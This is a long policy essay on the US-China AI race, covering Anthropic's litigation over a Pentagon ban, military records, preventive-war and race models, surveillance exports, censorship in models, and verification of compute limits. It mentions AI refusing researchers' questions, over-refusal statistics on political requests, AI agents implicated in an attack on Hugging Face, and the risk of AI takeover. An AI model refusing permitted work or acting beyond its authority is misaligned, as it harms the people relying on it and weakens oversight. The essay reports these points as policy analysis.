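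Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. The law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the judge found that enforcing contract terms in good faith was neither. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other law by two votes to one. That law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

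A commander can reasonably worry that a model might stop cooperating in the middle of a battle, and the government had some evidence of this problem. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

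Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, since the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from one company that look much like those it rejected from another. The difference may be who decides whether a particular operation violates the limits. OpenAI says a company's role is to inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

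Anthropic could refuse its government, win in one court and keep growing, with a reported valuation above $900 billion. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused the PLA. But Anthropic's refusal did little to limit the American military, because other companies were willing to take the work. Competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety, and it also makes a company that refuses easy to replace.

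The ruling could also weaken one defence against coups, which is training AI to refuse to take part in them. On the majority's reading, such training could itself be grounds for excluding a model's developer.

### How ready has each state been to use force?

The United States has used its armed forces abroad far more often than China has. The Military Intervention Project, a dataset by Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft, lists almost 400 American interventions from 1776 to 2019. Half of them came after 1950 and more than a quarter after the Cold War. The count includes threats and displays of force as well as wars, so it overstates how often Americans fought.

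The dataset stops before two large operations. In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Later that year, the US Air Force flew an average of 250 sorties a day against Iran for 38 days, according to RealClearDefense's *PME Controversy?*.

China last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam in February with more than 200,000 troops and withdrew after about a month. It has fought smaller clashes since then. Its navy killed 64 Vietnamese at a reef in the Spratly Islands in 1988, and a brawl on the Indian border in 2020 killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers.

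Kushi and Toft's project covers only the United States, so comparing countries requires another source. Alastair Iain Johnston used a dataset that defines militarised disputes the same way for every country, and found that between 1949 and 1992 China was more prone to them than most major powers, though less than the United States. Taylor Fravel's *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) counts 23 territorial disputes between China and its neighbours since 1949. China offered compromises in 17 and used force in six.

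For someone who lives far from both countries, American force has been the greater danger, but people in Taiwan have good reason to fear China more. Beijing claims the island, and a 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" to prevent its permanent separation. Xi told the party congress in 2022 that China would never promise to give up the use of force. William Burns, then head of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, though he added that this didn't mean Xi had decided to invade.

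### Would a decisive advantage change their behaviour?

A country's past use of force reflects its abilities as well as its aims. China has one acknowledged military base overseas, in Djibouti, while the United States has bases in dozens of countries. China may have stayed out of distant wars partly because it couldn't fight them. In the South China Sea, where it is stronger than its neighbours, it has built and armed artificial islands and rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims. It has mostly relied on coast guard ships and water cannon there, which is coercive but much less violent than bombing.

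The United States also intervened more often after the Soviet Union collapsed. The rough shares in Kushi and Toft's dataset imply about 2.4 interventions a year from 1950 to 1990 and at least 3.4 a year from 1991 to 2019. This increase is what one would expect if a strong rival had been holding Washington back, though it could have other causes.

The most encouraging precedent is America's monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some prominent people wanted to use it against the Soviet Union before Moscow had its own bomb, and Harry Truman didn't. But the monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States had few bombs and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Truman's restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a president would do if victory seemed possible with few losses.

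We can reasonably infer from each country's past conduct where it would use an advantage first, but not where it would stop. China would very probably press its claim to Taiwan. The United States would have more distant targets, since it already has commitments and enemies in most regions. Neither country's record gives reason to hope that it would use less force than before if no one could resist it.

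### Could a lead provoke a preventive war?

A country that expects to fall hopelessly behind may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Suppose the laggard scores outcomes from 0, where the leader can impose anything it likes, to 1, where the laggard gets everything it wants. It has a probability p of winning a war today, and war would cost it c. If it stays at peace while the leader's advantage grows, it expects to keep a share w. Attacking is better for the laggard when

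p − c > w.

A growing lead affects both sides of this comparison. Once the leader has turned its AI into weapons, p falls, which deters an attack. But the expectation that it will do so lowers w, which makes an attack more tempting. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | p | c | w | p − c | Does the laggard attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | No |
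| Large lead in models, not yet in weapons | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Large lead in both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | No |
| Large lead in models, but war would be nuclear | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | No |

The dangerous period comes after the laggard foresees the leader's military advantage and before the leader's forces have adopted advanced AI. If Ding is right about slow adoption, that period could last for years. But the laggard would also have longer to catch up, which would raise w and make war less attractive. The danger would be greatest if the lead grew suddenly but took several years to reach the battlefield.

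In principle the leader could prevent the war by promising the laggard a good share of the future. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains that such promises often fail because a state can't bind itself to keep them once it is strong enough to break them. American talk of using AI to defeat the CCP would lower w, so it could push Beijing towards striking first as well as towards cutting corners.

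Fravel found that China was most likely to use force over territory when its position in a dispute was getting worse, and a permanent American lead could make Beijing think its position on Taiwan is getting worse. The island also makes most of the world's leading AI chips. A blockade or invasion would badly hurt China's own economy, but it might slow American AI more than any other step Beijing could take. The chip controls that protect the American lead make such a move more tempting, because China has less to lose from cutting off chips it isn't allowed to buy.

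Rivals could try to stop the leader through sabotage, which would be cheaper than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would respond to a bid for dominance by disabling the AI project behind it, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. They think this threat could deter anyone from trying. It would work only if each side could tell how close the other was to dominance, and a country that misjudged this might attack an ordinary data centre or wait too long. Keeping copies of a model in many places would also weaken the threat.

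States have used force against dangerous technology before, but they have chosen weak targets. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, but President Lyndon Johnson decided against it, even though the United States was far stronger.

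### What nuclear weapons rule out

The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 nuclear warheads and the United States about 3,700 in its military stockpile. An attack that destroyed 99 per cent of China's warheads would leave six. Missile defences might stop some of those, but a leader that relied on them would risk losing several cities. Conquering a nuclear power would therefore require near-perfect success on the first attempt, in an operation that nobody could rehearse.

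Advanced AI might eventually make such an attack possible. It could help track submarines and mobile launchers, break into command systems and guide interceptors. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. But most of these methods need hardware that takes years to build, and the rival could use that time to add warheads, decoys and better hiding places. A lead of four to nine months is too short to build the hardware unless AI speeds up manufacturing as much as research.

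The attempt could be dangerous even if it failed. A government that feared for its arsenal might prepare to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, leaving only minutes to discover a false alarm. AI advisers could make this worse. Probasco and colleagues recommend talks with China on using such systems responsibly, to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

Nuclear weapons also fail to deter many hostile acts short of all-out war. They haven't stopped the United States and China from hacking each other, and they might not stop a blockade of Taiwan, since Washington would have to risk a nuclear exchange to break it. They offer even less protection to other states. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most of the rest have no formal promise from a nuclear power to defend them. The leader could therefore threaten most of the world even if it could never safely attack Washington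 or Beijing.

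## What would the leader's influence mean for other countries?

Few countries will face an American or Chinese attack, but most will depend on one of the two for their best AI. Even India can't expect to keep up. In 2024 its government set aside 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) for a national AI programme, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). By Chan's figures, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A leader can influence a country in India's position by selling it AI systems, supplying the models its people download, writing technical standards, or threatening to cut off access.

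### Do surveillance exports strengthen autocrats?

The economists who found that facial recognition helps Chinese police contain unrest have also studied its export. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. The researchers started from a bibliography by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, then searched company websites and news reports, and had people check the deals their software found. Because China exports so much in general, they compared these sales with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products.

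The table gives their results for the 100 largest economies. "Weaker regimes" here means autocracies and weak democracies, which score below 7 out of 10 on a standard index of democracy.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance AI deals abroad | 238 | 211 |
| Countries that bought | 83 | 57 |
| Average deals per weaker regime | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Extra likelihood of selling to weaker regimes | 22 percentage points | About zero |
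| Do weaker regimes buy more in years of unrest? | Yes | No sign of it |

The 22-point estimate accounts for where China sells its other advanced technology, but it is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 42 points. The timing of deals is stronger evidence. When unrest in a weaker regime was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese deal that year rose by 7 to 10 points, and that chance had not been rising beforehand. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, so the buyers probably wanted the technology to control protest.

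It is less clear that the purchases keep governments in power. In weaker regimes that bought more Chinese systems during unrest, election quality also fell further. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the systems caused this, since a government that is tightening control may buy cameras and rig elections at the same time. Purchases of American systems during unrest were associated with a decline of about the same size, though that estimate is less precise. One of the 21 heaviest buyers of Chinese systems during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23, but chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five.

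An American lead wouldn't end the supply of facial recognition either. The average weaker regime in the sample made 8.5 deals, and almost two thirds of them were with companies from neither China nor the United States. Facial recognition also doesn't require the most capable models, so Chinese companies could keep selling it even if China were behind.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) has better evidence on cause and effect. It covers 153 projects by Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017. For each recipient, it uses data from countries without such projects to estimate what would have happened without them. In autocracies, the projects increased internet filtering, internet shutdowns and monitoring of social media by 20 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about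 10 per cent of that gap. The projects had no consistent effect in democracies.

These outcomes are experts' ratings, and an expert who sees Huawei's logo everywhere might give worse ratings for that reason alone. But Chinese aid and weapons had no similar effect on the ratings, which makes such bias less likely. The projects can also be very small. In 2015 the Chinese ambassador presented Uganda's president with a system of 20 cameras at ten points in Kampala. By 2018 the security services were using Huawei technology to track the opposition politician Bobi Wine.

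### Do political values travel with the equipment?

Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who study internet governance, are sceptical that China can spread authoritarianism through infrastructure. In a passage that Jeffrey Ding quotes in ChinAI, they compare this fear to the old American hope that the internet would spread democracy. The internet didn't liberate China, Russia or Iran, and they argue that a Chinese-style internet should be no more likely to increase repression by governments that haven't already embraced authoritarianism.

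The Huawei results support them on this point. Costa Rica was one of the company's largest customers and is still a democracy with a good reputation for protecting privacy online. But the reply offers little reassurance to the people who already live under autocrats, about seven in ten worldwide by V-Dem's count, because equipment can make an autocrat more effective without changing his values.

Buyers' demand also explains much of China's influence. *The Beijing Effect* argues that governments in emerging economies ask for Chinese-built networks and copy Chinese data rules because they want control over their own data and faster digital growth. Cambodia fits this account. Its 2021 decree created a national internet gateway, which Tech Policy Press' *Understanding the Digital Silk Road* describes as a local version of China's Great Firewall. Cambodia's government had already had the main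 opposition party dissolved in 2017, so its interest in censorship did not depend on Beijing's influence.

Spying is a risk whichever leader supplies the equipment. CNAS (2023) cites a report in Le Monde that the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which China paid for, had secretly sent data to Shanghai every night. China denied it. In 2013 Germans learned that American intelligence had monitored Angela Merkel's phone, even though Germany is an American ally.

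Technical standards look like the weakest channel of influence. In 2019 Huawei proposed a new core protocol for the internet, called New IP, to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Critics said it would build authoritarianism into the network. Mueller and Yoo (2023), in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?*, find it equally plausible that the motive was commercial, because China already censors its internet very effectively with existing protocols. Other governments blocked the proposal, and the standard would have been voluntary even if approved.

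AI standards could matter more in countries that can't afford to write their own. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were shaping the ITU's standards for facial recognition, and that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. But even in those countries, a government that wanted to spy on its citizens could already buy the equipment.

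### Censorship in models that anyone can download

Chinese open-weight models have spread faster than any other Chinese AI export. Chan testified that they have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers from Japan to Africa build on them because the models are good and cost little or nothing. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Most of the best American models are closed, so foreign developers have to pay American companies to use them.

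Much of Beijing's censorship goes abroad with Chinese models because developers train it into them. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers 22 per cent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

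The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain most of it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation is the cause. Switching to English reduced the refusals, but by much less than switching to an American model. Running the model on one's own computer doesn't solve the problem either. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its output.

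This slant hardly matters to a company that uses Qwen to answer questions about bookings, but it matters far more to a student in Manila who asks about the South China Sea, or to anyone in Taiwan. *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly, so the slant isn't uniform.

American models have a related problem. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created, asked ten models, including at least one from DeepSeek, for material criticising political leaders. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests about leaders in countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about leaders in freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those laws don't apply. Claude Sonnet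 4 produced every protest flyer the testers requested against Donald Trump and King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand.

Chinese state media also affect American models through their training data. In a study in Nature, which Osmonbekov also covers, researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. They then trained an old Meta model on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, and its answers became more favourable to Beijing nearly 80 per cent of the time.

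An American lead therefore wouldn't guarantee uncensored AI to a user in Bangkok. The American refusals look easier to avoid, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Board's requests. But outsiders can retrain an open Chinese model, as Perplexity did with R1, while only Anthropic can change what a closed Claude model refuses.

### What can the leader take away?

If a country runs its hospitals and tax offices on foreign AI, the supplier can threaten to cut off access. The United States has used this kind of leverage even against friends. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images for about a week while pressing Kyiv to negotiate. China has done the same with goods that others can't easily replace. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese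 factories, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production.

The damage from losing access to the leader's AI depends on the next best option. In a hypothetical case, American AI would add $100 billion a year to a country's economy, and using a free Chinese model instead would add $80 billion. If Washington cut off access, the country would lose $20 billion a year, which is also the most that American companies could charge it. Without the Chinese model, both the loss and the maximum charge would be $100 billion. A country that can't lead should therefore want a strong second supplier, whichever country is ahead.

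A close second supplier protects buyers from high prices and threats, but in the race models it also leaves the leader less room for caution. Someone in Jakarta has to weigh a better bargaining position against a higher risk of AI takeover, which would kill or disempower Indonesians along with everyone else.

Open-weight models offer the best protection against being cut off, because a supplier can't take back a copy a country has already downloaded. But the copy becomes outdated, and no developer has to publish the next one. Meta published its Llama models and then kept Muse Spark closed, and Alibaba has held back the weights of its newest flagship model. A downloaded model also needs chips to run on, and the United States controls the supply of the best ones. Chinese models will therefore only partly free other countries from dependence on the United States until China can export large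 numbers of good chips.

### Two offers

China presents itself as the partner of countries that can't build their own AI. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Xi urged governments to use open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build their abilities, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". At the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group, The Daily Jagran reports. At the 2025 summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, Xi promoted China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

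The American offer is more commercial. Under an order Trump signed in July 2025, groups of companies put together export packages that include chips, data centres, models and applications, and federal agencies help with loans and diplomacy. Ding thinks an all-American system is fanciful. He points out that Perplexity, a leading American start-up, lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, chaired by Xi, Trump told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had imposed its new chip licences on Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, all APEC members. In practice, the United States regulates other countries' data centres while rejecting rules that would bind American companies. This makes China's talk of shared governance attractive even to governments that distrust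 Beijing.

Neither offer gives other countries much say over how the leader develops its most dangerous systems. Xi's proposals are mainly about access, and China hasn't offered foreigners a veto over what DeepSeek trains. Cheap models and training courses are still worth having for a poor country. A rich country may prefer the American package, because the products are better and it can pay for them. India has ties to both sides. It belongs to BRICS, and in February 2026 it signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration on AI and chip supply chains. It supports global collaboration on safety but wants rules it can adapt to its own needs.

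### Which leader do people elsewhere prefer?

Gallup regularly asks about 1,000 adults in each of more than 130 countries whether they approve of the job performance of the leadership of the United States and of China. In 2025 median approval was 36 per cent for China and 31 per cent for the United States. A year earlier the United States had led by 39 to 32, so most of the change came from the drop in US approval.

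In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted various powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share with at least some trust was 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

The two countries rank differently in the surveys, partly because the questions differ and partly because Pew covers fewer countries, many of them rich American allies. Neither survey included a question about which country should have the most capable AI. But they show that most people outside the two countries don't trust either government very much, and that many would rather have rules written by a government that isn't going to lead in AI.

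### Would the leader share the gains?

If transformative AI makes its owners enormously rich, other countries could benefit through cheap services, shares in the companies or direct aid. Cheap services are the most likely, and Chinese open-weight models already provide them. Shares will mostly help people with savings. Neither government has promised foreigners a fixed part of the profits from AI.

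Covid vaccines are a useful precedent because they were valuable, scarce and controlled by a few countries. By May 2021 China had exported about 250 million doses and the United States about 3 million, according to the data company Airfinity. The United States vaccinated its own people first, then became the largest donor, giving away more than 600 million doses. China sold most of what it exported. A poor country would have got doses sooner from China but more free doses from the United States.

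In 2024 the United States gave $63 billion in official aid, while most estimates of China's aid are below $10 billion. But in July 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency. China has removed tariffs on imports from nearly all African countries, but it is also collecting on old loans. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calculated that developing countries owed China $35 billion in repayments in 2025.

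We can infer only a little from this conduct about what either country would do with a much larger lead. Chinese companies publish their models partly because they are behind and want customers, and a company that pulled ahead would have more to gain from charging for its models. American generosity has depended on competition too. US official aid fell from 0.21 per cent of national income in 1990 to 0.09 per cent in 1997, after the Soviet Union collapsed and Washington no longer had to compete with it for friends. If that pattern holds, other countries should expect better terms while the two powers are still competing for their support than after either has won.

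## Can rivals agree on limits, so that it matters less who leads?

Competition between the United States and China can get other countries better terms, but it also pushes developers to take risks. If the two governments agreed on the same safety limits and kept to them, the danger of AI takeover would depend less on which country was ahead, and most of SoerenMind's reason for favouring China would disappear.

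The extended race model shows how this could work. Suppose each country has one project, the follower's enmity is 0.8, and both governments enforce a minimum safety level of 0.6. The follower can no longer win by abandoning its precautions, so the leader can choose a safety level equal to the minimum plus its lead, up to 1, without falling behind.

| Leader's lead | Leader's safety without an agreement | Leader's safety with a minimum of 0.6 |
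|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 |

These figures are the same whichever country leads. Without an agreement, there is a point during a change of leader when nobody takes any precautions, whereas with an agreement safety never falls below 0.6.

Coordination among domestic companies still matters, because they train the models that agreements between governments are meant to limit. Suppose a domestic rival only 0.1 behind the leader avoids the rule. If the leader obeys it and sets its safety at 0.6, the rival can win with safety just under 0.5, so the agreement helps the less careful company.

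Beijing has the authority to bind its laboratories, but it has never shown that it can inspect their training runs. Washington would probably need a new law to bind its own, which would also remove the companies' antitrust worries. A formal treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, but a later president can easily abandon an agreement that skips the Senate, as Trump did in 2018 with Obama's nuclear deal with Iran.

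Firm control also makes cheating easier. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992. An American president would find it harder to hide something so large, although Franklin Roosevelt kept the Manhattan Project from nearly all of Congress during the war. The control that SoerenMind admires would help China keep a promise, but outsiders would find it harder to trust that China was keeping it.

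### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, as it had climate talks, while the American team treated them as a matter of national security. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that former US officials are among those sceptical of such talks.

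Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that they signed nothing and that Trump, when asked which guardrails they had discussed, said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Bessent then spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue between the governments, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

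The clearest result of the year came from the September summit in Washington, where the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI".

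Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expected the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

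Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own large developers report serious incidents, and then agree on when to alert each other. A hotline therefore also depends on coordination within each country, because a government can't use it to warn the other about an incident that a company hasn't yet reported. OpenAI, for example, didn't connect the July attack on Hugging Face with its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

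On 10 November Bessent described a broader agenda for the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

It is harder to establish what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November. Even the wording of Trump's APEC speech that day is uncertain. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", but IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, has "robust" instead of "globalist". Opposing all robust rules would rule out a strict deal with even one rival, which a president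 who opposes only globalist rules could still accept.

Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". When the interviewer asked what "minimum" meant, he said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). HuffPost Greece, drawing on Reuters, carried the same remarks. At the White House the next day, NPR reported, he promised "joint guardrails, the two of us", again without giving details.

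China's official account doesn't mention guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the foreign ministry's version adds that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it describes no specific mechanism. "Minimum guardrails" is therefore Trump's description of a conversation, and only the September channel and dialogue appear in both governments' statements.

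Bessent also said on 20 November that both sides had agreed "that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than the pledge Xi and Joe Biden made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons but appeared in both governments' written accounts. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the new commitment would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even if both sides keep the commitment, a commander could launch a drone swarm that chooses its own targets.

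### What would inspectors have to check?

None of this limits what either country may develop. A real limit needs something inspectors can count, and the usual candidate is computing power, because training a leading model takes so much of it.

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in China's draft export rules, would take about 32,000 of these chips three months. The chips would draw around 45 megawatts, including cooling, which is hard to hide if they are all in one building.

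| What to check | What is possible now | How a cheat could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Compare the sales records of the few companies that make the best ones | Smuggle chips, or make them in factories that inspectors can't enter |
| Data centres | Find the largest by satellite, from their cooling equipment and power lines | Spread one training run over many small sites |
| Training runs | Read the records that a developer agrees to show | Leave a run out of the records |
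| Unreleased models | Test those that a developer agrees to share | Keep the best model secret |

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests how to make the third row more reliable. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced the model in the snapshot. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

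The inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1 per cent of the declared chips were doing forbidden work, checking 300 at random would catch at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. But the inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. The Institute for Progress estimated that smuggling would supply 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, which suggests how much a count of legal sales could miss.

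Both governments would also have to trust the chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and later built optional software that can show which country a chip is in. Under a treaty, Beijing might have to accept functions similar to those it objected to in the H20. Washington would presumably be just as suspicious of Chinese-designed monitoring hardware.

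Any fixed limit would also weaken over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needed 32,000 chips today would need about 4,000 in two years. The limit would have to fall too, and inspectors would have to visit much smaller data centres.

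So the two countries could already check each other's largest sites and most legal chip sales reasonably well. But neither can confirm what the other's chips are computing unless the other lets inspectors in, and no pair of rivals has tried such inspections for AI.

### Containing each other's AI

One proposal, mutual containment, is for the United States and China to ban particular kinds of AI and verify that neither is building them. Its premise is that building such an AI first isn't enough to make a country safe. Even if the United States had an AI that could reliably disrupt China's nuclear command, it would be in danger if China later built one that could disrupt American command only some of the time. Each side would therefore benefit from accepting limits in return for limits on the other.

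Inspection has to be fast, though it doesn't have to be perfect, because the benefit of cheating grows the longer the other side complies. If inspectors found a secret project after two months, the cheating side would be about two months ahead. If the project stayed hidden for a year, that side would have gained more than the American lead measured in 2026.

Banned AI systems are harder to define than banned missiles. An AI that finds flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair could also find them for an attacker. Banning AIs with this ability would give up the defensive benefits, but if the agreement banned only attacks, both countries would still have the systems they fear. A cap on computing power avoids this problem, but it would also block harmless models that need as much computing power as the dangerous ones.

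A deal between two countries would cover almost all leading developers in 2026. As training got cheaper, it would have to cover more countries, including some with little reason to respect limits they hadn't helped write.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that such limits would sacrifice too many benefits, because the AI systems that matter for war will matter even more for medicine, science and the economy. They propose that both countries advance together instead. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so each country could always have the other's best model, and neither could then gain a decisive advantage from a better one.

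A simple promise to share would fail, because a country could secretly keep its best model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging two of the top laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that stays ahead of everybody else.

- It would hire the best researchers from both countries, and both governments would channel their AI investments into it.
- It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each fitted to its country's politics and values.
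- The two countries would divide the computing power for running finished models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without chips.

The proposal solves the secrecy problem only while the joint laboratory is the best. Either government could take the laboratory's model home, improve it in a secret data centre and pull ahead. To rule that out, inspectors would have to check both countries' data centres, as they would for containment.

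The equal split is also hard to imagine. If the United States has ten times China's computing power, as Alexander estimates, America would have to give up 45 per cent of what it has, and China would get more than five times what it has now. That would completely reverse the chip controls. The Chinese version of the model would presumably have to pass Beijing's political tests, so American researchers would be helping to build a censored model.

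People in other countries might have the most to fear from a joint laboratory. Two suppliers now compete for their business, and a joint laboratory could leave them with one, controlled by the world's two most powerful governments. It would still reduce the pressure to race, which helps everyone, and Goldstein and Salib are right that sharing removes one motive for a preventive war. But the two governments could start by sharing safety tests, which reveals much less than sharing models.

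### Should the leader negotiate from far ahead?

Anthropic claims that talks go best when the American lead is large. This is plausible, because a country that still hopes to win has little reason to stop racing. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, and that this complicates any talks. He thought the summit's limited results might already be near the most that the relationship could support.

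Fear of American AI may also make Beijing more willing to negotiate. According to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Chinese leaders worry that American firms will develop powerful cyber tools and deny them to China while Chinese networks remain exposed. That gives China an incentive to support common practices on misuse and crisis communication.

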